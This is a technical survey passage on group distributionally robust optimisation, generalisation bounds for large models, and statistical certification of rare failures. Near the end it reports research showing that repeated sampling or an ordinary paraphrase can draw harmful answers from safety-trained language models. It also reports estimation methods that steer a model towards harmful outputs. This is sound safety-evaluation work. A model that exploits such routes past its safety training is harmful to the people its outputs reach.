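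Zhang and colleagues' 2024 paper on stochastic approximation analyses two better ways of sampling. One is stochastic mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent that lets θ and w use different measures of distance. The learner draws one example from every group at each step, so no scaling is needed. This method takes about (G²D² + log k)/ε² steps with k examples each, or k(G²D² + log k)/ε² examples in total. They quote this total as k·log k/ε², treating G and D as constants. The full bound multiplies G²D² by k, much as separate learning multiplies d by k.

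The other method draws only one example per step, from group i with probability w_i, and uses it for both updates. The example's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the weighted loss and has length at most G, so updating θ requires only G²D²/ε² examples. The weights are harder to update because the learner sees the loss of only one group at each step, which makes this a multi-armed bandit problem.

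After sampling an example from group i, the learner gives that group a score of (1 − loss)/(w_i + γ), gives every other group a score of zero, and lowers the weights of groups with high total scores. Dividing by w_i compensates for how rarely some groups are sampled. The small constant γ limits the influence of any single example. If w_i is 0.1%, one patient with a loss of 0 adds 1,000 to the group's score when γ is zero, but about 91 when γ is 0.01. Adding γ makes the estimates slightly biased but much less variable. The total number of examples is (G²D² + k·log k)/ε².

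The table uses k = 50, ε = 0.05 and G²D² = 100, and leaves out constants.

| Sampling rule | Order of the bound | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A uniformly random group at each step | k²(G²D² + ln k)/ε² | 104 million |
| Every group at each step | k(G²D² + ln k)/ε² | 2.1 million |
| One group at each step, drawn by weight | (G²D² + k·ln k)/ε² | 118,000 |
| Lower bound for any method | (G²D² + k)/ε² | 60,000 |

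With constants included, Zhang and colleagues' bounds on the expected error give 83 million examples for sampling every group and 4.0 million for the bandit method. Both are far below the 10¹³ given by the theorem for VC classes.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allows any number r of examples per step, from 1 to k, and r may change from step to step. This suits a hospital group whose annotators have more time on some days than on others. At each step, one example comes from a group drawn according to the weights, and the other r − 1 come from other groups chosen at random. For any fixed r, the paper's total is again k·log k/ε² examples, with G and D treated as constants. However, the extra examples do not improve the updates to θ, so the count with G and D included is about (r·G²D² + k·log k)/ε². In the example from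 the table, r = 10 reduces the number of steps from 118,000 to 48,000 but raises the number of examples to 478,000.

### A gap in two proofs

The 2022 algorithm of Haghtalab and colleagues reuses each set of k examples for k rounds. Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in its analysis. By the third round of a block, the model depends on weights that depend on the reused examples, so those examples no longer give unbiased estimates of the model's losses. Splitting the game into interleaved sequences, as the original proof does, doesn't remove this dependence. Haghtalab and colleagues have since replaced the reuse with a bandit method.

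The rate stated in the 2022 paper still holds for a finite class H. Let Θ be the set of probability distributions over H. The expected loss is linear in θ, and with the right measure of distance, D² is log|H| and G is 1. The bandit bound is then (log|H| + k·log k)/ε², apart from the dependence on δ.

*Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond* (Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka, 2022) introduced bandit methods to group DRO and gave an upper bound with k in place of k·log k, which would match the lower bound exactly. Zhang and colleagues object that the proof evaluates the final model only against group weights fixed in advance, whereas the worst group depends on the final model. Whether the log k factor is necessary therefore remains open.

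The lower bound of Soma and colleagues doesn't have this problem, and it holds even for a model with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. Raising θ increases the expected loss at hospital k and reduces it at all the others. The best θ depends on whether one of the others has a slightly higher loss than the rest. As in the earlier example with one exceptional hospital, the learner has to check each of these other hospitals, which takes about k/ε² examples in total. The G²D² term comes from ordinary convex optimisation on one distribution.

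### Why the VC dimension is absent

Proofs use VC dimension when the empirical errors of all hypotheses have to be accurate at once. Gradient descent on fresh examples doesn't require this. Each example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, and for a convex loss the learner's average regret after T steps is of order GD/√T, whatever sequence of mixtures the adversary plays. This avoids the obstacle that Awasthi and colleagues described for VC classes, where some sequences of distributions force the learner to draw dk/ε² examples.

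Hinge loss is zero when a classifier's answer is correct by a required margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the score falls short of that margin. For a linear classifier with this loss, G is at most 1 if each patient's record is a vector of length at most 1, whether the record has 100 features or a million. The VC dimension would be 101 in the first case and 1,000,001 in the second. D limits the length of the classifier's weight vector, so the bound depends on the size of the weights, not their number.

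The guarantee also differs in that it compares the learner with the best θ in Θ, as measured by the convex loss. A worst-case hinge loss within ε of the minimum doesn't imply a worst-case error rate within ε of OPT. If the loss can reach M instead of 1, the k term in the bounds grows by a factor of M². For weight vectors of length up to 10, the hinge loss can reach 11, which makes the k term 121 times larger.

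### When only a few groups matter

Soma and colleagues' lower bound uses groups with almost equal losses, so the learner can't safely ignore any of them. In many real problems, though, a few groups are clearly the hardest. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) calls a problem (λ, β)-sparse if, for every θ, there is a set of at most β groups whose losses are all at least λ higher than the loss of any group outside the set. The set can change with θ.

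Their algorithm first draws enough examples from every group to estimate its loss at every θ to within a fraction of λ. It then plays the bandit game, but at each step it considers only the groups that currently stand out. For a model with p parameters, the total is

kp/λ² + (G²D² + β)/ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove a lower bound of (G²D² + β)/ε², so the second term can't be much smaller.

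Suppose two of 50 hospitals always stand out by λ = 0.2, with p = 10, GD = 1 and ε = 0.005. The formula gives 132,500 examples, compared with about 2 million if all 50 hospitals matter. At ε = 0.05 the advantage is much smaller (13,700 against 20,400), because the initial survey accounts for most of the examples. The survey also makes the total depend on the number of parameters again, since its estimates have to be accurate for every θ at once. Its constant is also large, and with δ = 0.05 the proof requires about 130 million examples from each hospital.

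In practice, much smaller surveys can work. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm that adjusts λ as it runs. They used the Adult dataset, which contains census records of 48,842 people, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and formed ten groups from race and gender. Within 3,000 steps the algorithm had narrowed the ten groups to two, although its final gap λ was only 1/512. It came within 0.00004 of the best worst-case loss with fewer than 400,000 samples, while the bandit method of Zhang and colleagues had difficulty getting that close after nearly a million.

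More than 60% of the samples came from American Indian and Eskimo women, a group with only 186 people in the dataset, so the algorithm must have drawn the same records repeatedly. This experiment therefore measures how fast a method minimises the worst loss on stored records, not how well the classifier would predict the incomes of other women in that group.

### Fixed datasets

When training uses a fixed dataset, computing time and accuracy on new cases are separate questions. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) studies only computing time. For smooth convex losses and k groups averaging N examples each, its method minimises the worst group's training loss to within ε in about k·√(N·ln k)/ε operations, compared with k·ln k/ε² for stochastic mirror descent. With 50 hospitals, 1,200 records each and ε = 0.001,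 that is 3.4 million operations instead of 196 million. But chance alone can shift an error rate measured on 1,200 patients by a percentage point or more, so solving the training problem to within a tenth of a point does little to improve accuracy on future patients.

Hospitals also supply different amounts of data. Under the plain worst-case objective, the smallest sample would determine the guarantee for every hospital. Zhang and colleagues therefore rescale the losses so that larger samples give better guarantees. If hospital i supplies n_i examples and the smallest sample has size n_min, the excess loss at hospital i, measured against the optimum of the rescaled problem, is of order (1/n_min + 1/√n_i)·log k. With samples of 1,000 and 100,000, and leaving out the logarithm, this is 0.033 for the hospital with the smaller sample and 0.004 for the other.

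### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues applied group DRO to neural networks in 2019, on three datasets where a misleading shortcut works for most examples.

Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can classify most images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never", and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs have a second sentence that contains such a word and follows from the first.

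Each combination of label and shortcut is a group, so there are four groups in each image dataset and six in MultiNLI. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50, an image network, and BERT, an early language model. They compared ordinary training (ERM) with group DRO under three settings: standard training, a much stronger penalty on large weights, and early stopping. The table gives test accuracies in percent.

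| Setting | Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong penalty | CelebA | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
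| Stopped early | Waterbirds | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Stopped early | CelebA | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Stopped early | MultiNLI | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, the networks classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, the largest loss is nearly the same as the average, so the adversary has no high-loss group to upweight. Poor worst-group accuracy appears only on new examples. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement in this regime. This is true for CelebA and nearly true for MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds worst-group accuracy rose by 17 points. The Waterbirds networks trained with and without group DRO both fit all the training images, so the difference must come from which of the many perfect fits each one reached.

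A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting the training data perfectly, so it makes errors on some training images. With the strong penalty, ERM made these errors in the small groups and classified only 36% of the training images in the worst Waterbirds group correctly. Group DRO classified 97.5% correctly in its worst group, and most of this accuracy carried over to new images.

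Even with the strong penalty, small groups generalised worse. On Waterbirds, accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_i to each group's training loss, where n_i is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by validation. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for one of 3,500, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy rose from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA and from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by three points. The correction has the 1/√n form of the statistical bounds, but C is not derived from any measure of the network's capacity.

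A simpler remedy is to sample all groups equally often. After a wider search over settings, this reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below both ERM's 66.4% and group DRO's 77.7%.

For convex losses, there are always fixed group weights for which the worst-case optimum also minimises the weighted average loss. For other losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with one parameter and two data points in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average leads to a worst-case loss of 1. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so even the best fixed weights don't guarantee a robust network.

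### Resampling and balancing

Haghtalab and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2022 with a version of their own algorithm. It draws training examples from the groups in proportion to the groups' weights, whereas standard group DRO samples all groups equally and multiplies each example's loss by its group's weight. Their version did much better under standard settings, with worst-group accuracies of 86.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 70.3% on MultiNLI. They conclude that strong regularisation isn't essential and that reweighting the losses makes the adversary too weak.

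The CelebA result supports the claim, since group DRO reached only about 41% there under the same settings. But the proposed method isn't reliably better than group DRO, since it fell to 43.1% on MultiNLI with early stopping, where group DRO reached 77.7%.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether an adversary is necessary. They added CivilComments, a dataset for recognising toxic online comments. One of their baselines samples the groups equally often, and another discards data until every group is the same size as the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method, ran each five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

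| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discarding data | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

These three methods that use group labels differed statistically significantly only on MultiNLI, where group DRO was more than eight points ahead. On Waterbirds, discarding data left 224 of 4,795 images, and networks trained on them did at least as well as those trained on the full dataset.

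ERM reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' table. Much of the apparent benefit of group DRO on this dataset therefore depends on how thoroughly researchers tune the ERM baseline. That tuning depends on group labels. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for discarding data.

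Discarding data can help because extra examples from a large group also strengthen the shortcut. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) studies support vector machines, linear classifiers whose boundary depends on the training points closest to it. It proves that discarding data to balance the groups lowers worst-group error when the data have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common. A general sample-complexity bound can't show this because it gives an amount of data that is enough for any problem, not the effect of more data on a particular training method.

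### What the image and text experiments can test

The theorems predict how the number of fresh examples must grow with k and model complexity. None of these network experiments varies k on a fixed task or measures the smallest sample that reaches a target. They use existing datasets with four to six groups, so a learner can't draw more examples from a chosen group, such as waterbirds on land. The experiments can show that one training method gives better worst-group accuracy than another on a given dataset, but they can't confirm or refute a rate of d + k.

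The networks' successes are consistent with the lower bounds, which concern the hardest problem in a class. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and a worst-case bound for such a flexible class is uninformative about a group of 56 images. Idrissi and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they needed the 224 images only to adapt it to an easy task.

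Soma and colleagues came closer to testing the scaling. They trained linear classifiers with 500 features on 10, 50 and 100 synthetic groups, and the advantage of bandit sampling over uniform sampling grew with the number of groups, as the convex rates predict. However, each group consisted of 1,000 fixed points, which they used both to train the classifiers and to measure the loss, so the experiment supports the theory of how fast the algorithms converge but doesn't test accuracy on new data.

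### Training language models

Language models rarely reach zero training loss. Many different words can follow the same text, so even a very good model has a substantial loss, and fitting one source better can worsen the fit to another. The groups therefore keep different losses during training, and the adversary can still shift weight toward those with higher loss.

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to choose the proportions of web pages, code, books and other kinds of text in a language model's training data. They first trained a small reference model, then trained a second small model with group DRO, scoring each source by how much the second model's loss on it exceeded the reference model's. This objective is close to minimax regret. They averaged the adversary's weights over the second run and used the result as the data mixture for a large model, which they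 trained in the ordinary way.

In the main experiment, a model with 280 million parameters set the data mixture for one with 8 billion. The large model reached the baseline's accuracy on downstream tasks in 2.6 times fewer steps and ended 6.5 percentage points higher on average. Its loss also improved on every source, including those that the new mixture used less. This is good evidence that the adversary's weights can make pretraining more efficient. But the worst-case guarantee doesn't apply to the large model, because it isn't trained against the adversary and its loss isn't convex.

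Preference training adjusts a model using people's choices between pairs of answers, and different groups may prefer different answers. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) treat each group's choices as a distribution and give more weight to groups with a high cumulative loss. They prove convergence for log-linear models, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is linear in the parameters up to normalisation. In experiments with opinion data from several countries, the method improved results for the worst-off groups.

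Disagreement between groups can keep the worst-group loss high no matter how many comparisons the model is trained on, just as it can when hospitals use different diagnostic criteria. The group weights then determine which groups' preferences the model fits more closely.

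## Training bounds and test bounds for one large model

A developer might use these theorems to argue that a particular model behaves acceptably wherever people use it. The argument needs at least five premises.

1. The k listed contexts cover every context in which people will use the model.
2. The samples represent each context faithfully.
3. The loss measures the behaviour that matters.
4. Within a context, the average loss is what matters.
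5. Training finds a near-minimiser of the worst-case loss, in a hypothesis class of moderate capacity.

If all five premises hold and OPT is small, the model has a small average loss in every context of use. Premises 1 to 3 connect the mathematics to the world outside the dataset. Premises 4 and 5 can fail even if the list of contexts is complete and the samples are perfect.

### The capacity of a neural network

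Premise 5 is easy to check for some kinds of network. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) covers feed-forward networks built from piecewise linear units. The most common such unit is the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most order WL·log W, and some networks reach order WL·log(W/L).

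The VC dimension can exceed the number of weights because one weight can store many labels. In the lower-bound construction, each input is a pair (j, i), and its label is the i-th binary digit of a number a_j. The network stores each a_j as a single weight. Its first layer selects a_j, and the later layers read its digits in blocks. With n of these weights, each m digits long, the network can label nm inputs in every possible way, and extra layers let it read more digits.

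For a billion weights and 50 layers, WL·log W is about 10¹². Including the constants changes this by less than a factor of ten. The construction gives a network of this size that shatters about 1.5 × 10¹¹ inputs, and the upper bound for 50 equally wide layers is about 8 × 10¹¹ inputs.

With d = 10¹² and ε = 0.05, d/ε² is 4 × 10¹⁴ labelled examples. Amber, a large collection of text for training language models, contains 1.2 × 10¹² tokens (words or pieces of words), about 1/300 as many. In the (d + k)/ε² bound, 100 contexts add only 40,000 examples, or one ten-billionth of the total. But for a single fixed network, where the general rate is dk/ε², 100 contexts raise the total to 4 × 10¹⁶.

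Most language models are transformers, whose attention layers fall outside the theorem. But they also contain large feed-forward blocks, so their capacity is unlikely to be much smaller. The other half of premise 5 is no easier to establish, because the learners in the theorems call a routine that finds the best hypothesis on a sample, and gradient descent on a non-convex loss is not guaranteed to find it.

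As with ResNet-50, an uninformative VC bound doesn't mean that a network predicts badly on new data.

### Bounds based on compression

One reply is that a trained network may use only a small part of its capacity. PAC-Bayes theory makes this precise with a prior, a probability distribution over models that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. In the simplest version, each model h receives a share P(h) of the failure probability δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that h's true error exceeds its error on n independent examples by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ·P(h) and adding up over all models gives a bound that holds for every model at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

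true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The analyst then chooses a way of encoding models as strings of bits and gives a model with a C-bit description a prior probability of 2^(−C). The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes about 0.69·C, so a model that compresses well gets a tight bound. The bound holds however training found the model, so nobody has to show that the model is a near-minimiser. It also limits the error itself, whereas the multi-distribution theorems limit only the excess over OPT.

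A billion weights at two bits each take 2 × 10⁹ bits to describe. At that size, keeping the gap between training error and true error within 5 percentage points takes about 2.8 × 10¹¹ independent examples, over a thousand times fewer than the VC bound requires.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds of this kind for language models, meaning bounds better than random guessing. The models had up to about 800 million parameters. Each independent example was a whole document, and there were so few documents that the models had to be compressed until they wrote ungrammatical text.

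*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents as data points. Tokens in a document depend on one another, so the proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Azuma's, which allows each observation to depend on the earlier ones. For LLaMA2 models stored at two bits per weight, the paper proves that the model's first choice of next token is wrong at most 47.5% of the time with 7 billion parameters, and at most 58.3% with 70 billion. Random guessing would be wrong 99.99% of the time. The larger model predicts text better but has a weaker guarantee because its description is longer. On Amber's 1.2 trillion tokens, the formula adds about 6 percentage points to the smaller model's error and 20 to the larger model's.

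Using tokens narrows what the guarantee covers. It bounds the average error when the next token is drawn again after each passage already in the dataset. It doesn't cover new passages, which make up most of a deployed model's input. Lotfi and colleagues found that, across GPT-2 models, an estimate of this average error correlates strongly with accuracy on other tasks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that correlation.

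Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use a sharper inequality that accounts for how much the loss varies. They study models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. The bounds tighten with scale because this ratio stays constant while larger models have less variable losses and are harmed less by rounding their weights. In a typical case, the training loss is about 2 nats per token and the bound on the true loss is 1.8 nats higher, at about 3.8. Random guessing would give about 11. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct token, and 3.8 nats to about 2%. The bound is informative but loose, and it is likewise restricted to passages from the training data.

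### Certifying a small update

The description can be much shorter if the bound covers only fine-tuning, because the base model is then part of the fixed decoder and only the update counts towards C. However, the base model must be independent of the data used for the bound, which can be hard to confirm when the data are a public benchmark.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) apply this to models trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They train one model with a large update, then train a second model with a tiny update to imitate it. The second model keeps 84–97% of the first one's performance, and its update compresses to about 1/15,000 of the size. In four domains, the guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and higher than the base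 model's accuracy.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) certifies error rates for judges, which are models that classify other models' outputs as safe or unsafe. The paper's most compact method learns between one and four numbers per layer, rounds them to a few bits, and stores one scale for the whole network. The smallest update to an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a dataset with about 300,000 labelled examples, the judges' certified error rates range from 16.9% to 22.6%. Updates made with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, take between 0.8 and 28 million bits, and their bounds are vacuous. The compact judges' measured error rates are 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than those of the LoRA judges.

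With 80 bits and 300,000 examples, the penalty for complexity is about one percentage point, so most of the certified error is error that the judges actually make. A safety judge that is wrong about one case in six is not very reliable, even if the certificate is tight.

Choosing a prompt is another small update. A 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 312 bits to specify if every prompt has the same prior probability, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points takes roughly 44,000 examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reduces this number with a more informative prior, under which some prompts have much shorter descriptions.

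None of these bounds for language models covers several distributions at once. Lamb and colleagues assume one fixed combination of prompts, generating model, system prompt and sampling settings, and changing any of these requires a new calculation. Zhu and colleagues prove their main theorem for one distribution of prompts. In the wider PAC-Bayes literature, *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to covering several distributions. It bounds risk measures that give extra weight to subgroups with high losses, and gives guarantees at the level of subgroups.

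To extend the simple formula to k contexts, the analyst applies it to each context separately, with δ/k in place of δ. This adds only ln k to the numerator, but the number of examples needed in each context still depends on the length of the model's whole description. The total is of order k·(C + ln(k/δ))/ε², which again multiplies the number of contexts by a measure of complexity. The 80-bit update takes 91 bits once the encoding also marks where the description ends. A gap of 5 points then requires about 13,200 examples for one context and 1.4 million for 100. For a model with a billion two-bit weights, 100 contexts would require 2.8 × 10¹³ examples.

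### Testing the finished model

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from a separate test set. A developer making a claim about one finished model can use such a test set without accounting for the model's capacity.

Fix the model, draw n new cases from each context, and record whether the model fails on each. As with a bad hypothesis in the realizable setting, the chance of seeing no failures in a context where the true rate is p or more is at most

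(1 − p)^n ≤ e^(−pn).

With a chance of δ/k for each context, a tester who sees no failures can conclude that every context's failure rate is below p, provided that

n ≥ ln(k/δ)/p.

The table gives the number of cases per context for δ = 0.05.

| Failure rate to rule out | 1 context | 100 contexts | 10,000 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 760 | 1,220 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 7,600 | 12,200 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 7.6 million | 12.2 million |

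With 100 contexts, the total is 760,000 test cases for a failure rate of 0.1% and 760 million for one in a million. The formula doesn't include the number of weights or the VC dimension, so a model with a trillion weights needs no more test cases than one with a thousand. The total also doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model, whether training converged, or whether the training data came from the same contexts.

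A test can allow a few failures, but it then needs more cases. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% in each of 100 contexts takes about 10,000 cases per context if the tester allows one failure in each, and about 12,100 if the tester allows two. The tester has to choose the number of cases in advance, because drawing more cases until the results look good enough invalidates the calculation.

If failures are common, the tester can measure the failure rate instead of ruling it out. By Hoeffding's inequality, ln(k/δ)/(2ε²) cases per context are enough to show that each true rate is at most ε above the measured one. Setting ε = 0.05 allows a comparison with the training bounds at a margin of 5 percentage points.

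| Basis of the guarantee | Examples, 1 context | Examples, 100 contexts |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension of 10¹², one fixed network (no constants) | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Compression, a billion two-bit weights | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 2.8 × 10¹³ |
| Compression, an 80-bit update | 13,200 | 1.4 million |
| Test of a finished model | 600 | 152,000 |

The test certifies an absolute failure rate, which is what matters for most claims about safety. It doesn't show that the model is close to the best in its class. Showing that can take far more data because the lowest error in the class is unknown.

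Lamb and colleagues defend training bounds on the grounds that labelled safety data are often scarce and a test set leaves fewer examples for training. Their smallest dataset has 792 examples. Testing on 200 of them gives a margin of 8.7 percentage points, while the simple compression formula gives about 20 points for an 80-bit update trained on all 792. Their own inequality is tighter than the simple formula when errors are rare, but the test set still looks competitive here. They also want to know which properties of a model make it generalise, which can't be learned from a test score.

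### Why the test data must be new

The step from p to (1 − p)^n assumes that the tester fixed the model before drawing the cases. Zhu and colleagues state the same condition for evaluating a fine-tuned model on a new distribution. If the choice of model didn't depend on the new data, the compression penalty disappears and only a Hoeffding term remains.

Reusing test cases after correcting the model on them can make its failure rate look too low. Suppose a model fails 76 of 7,600 test cases in one context, a rate of 1%. The developer adds a rule that corrects its answers to those 76 inputs, then repeats the test and finds no failures. The formula would now put the failure rate below 0.1%, but the model still fails on about 1% of new inputs. Retraining on the failures is less blatant and may well fix similar cases elsewhere, but the old test can't measure how many.

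A developer can reuse test cases to a limited extent, but needs more of them. If the developer picks the best of 1,000 models that were all fixed before the test, the guarantee has to cover all 1,000. The logarithm becomes ln(1,000·k/δ), and the number of cases required per context rises from 7,600 to 14,500. Lamb and colleagues account for selection in training bounds the same way, adding log₂ K bits to the description to record a choice among K configurations.

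Reusing the test data after revising the model in response to the results requires more cases. If the developer sees only a report of which of the 100 contexts passed, and revises the model by a procedure fixed in advance, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible reports and therefore up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible revised models. Covering all of them adds 69 to the logarithm, so testing the revised model on the old data takes about 77,000 cases per context. If the developer reads the failed cases, there are too many possible revisions for this argument to give a useful bound. Testing the revised model on new data takes only 7,600 cases per context, and the old failures can then go into the training data.

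Testing more models raises the chance that a bad one passes, even if each test uses new cases. Each bad model has up to a 5% chance of passing, so a developer who tests 20 of them has up to a 64% chance that at least one passes. Dividing δ by 20 keeps this overall chance to at most 5%, but raises the requirement to about 10,600 cases per context.

### Rare and severe failures

An average loss treats all failures alike unless the loss function distinguishes them. A failure rate of 0.1% may be acceptable for clumsy wording but not for help with a chemical weapon. The developer can define a separate loss that counts only severe failures, but the tolerable rate of those failures is very low. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of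 a harmful output, will produce one harmful output a day on average.

Direct testing is impractical for deployment at this scale. To show that a model will average less than one failure per N uses in each of 100 contexts, the tester needs 7.6·N test cases per context, with no failures. For a service with a billion uses a day in each context, a guarantee covering a single day would take 7.6 billion test cases per context.

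The average within a context also combines inputs with very different risks. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. An ordinary paraphrase of one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Someone who can ask repeatedly or rephrase the question is therefore much more likely to get a harmful answer than the average suggests.

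Several research groups have tried to estimate such small probabilities without waiting for failures to occur, by using assumptions in place of some of the test cases.

### Making the failure more common

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change. Angell and colleagues push the model towards harmful answers by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

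If 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is 100/(500 × 2,000), or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling from the original would probably find no harmful answers in 500 attempts. In experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm. The estimate is correct on average, but if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, a finite sample will usually miss it.

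In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) look for rare inputs instead of rare outputs. For transformers with one, two or four layers, they estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. The true probabilities, measured with 4.3 billion samples, lie between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method may run the model only 65,536 times.

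Two of the methods use importance sampling, with gradients that indicate which input tokens make the target more likely. Another, activation extrapolation, splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them across samples, so that n real activations give n² artificial ones. It does not search for a failure. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling.

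These experiments differ greatly from the use of a deployed model. The input tokens are drawn independently of one another, and the "failure" is a single token, which a developer could filter out. The reported accuracy is also somewhat inflated. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, partly because many estimates were exactly zero. They left each token out of the fit when scoring it, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that developers would have no true probabilities to fit in deployment.

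Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero, and a method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a million can be the product of six conditional probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. Their method had less bias than activation extrapolation on the same kind of small model. But activation extrapolation tends to overestimate, so it can score better when underestimates are penalized heavily. For a safety claim, an estimator that tends to overestimate may be preferable to one that is more accurate on average.

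### Extrapolating from the worst queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the probability that each evaluation query produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. The method converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, and extends the line to the size of the deployment.

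On this scale, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. If the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the factor is 2/3. The forecast failure probability is then about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. Developers can therefore use an evaluation to forecast failures even if none occurred in it.

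The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as evaluation queries and that the tail has a Gumbel shape. Extreme value theory predicts one of three tail shapes for a broad range of distributions, and the researchers give reasons to expect this one. The evaluation set must also be large enough to show where the tail begins.

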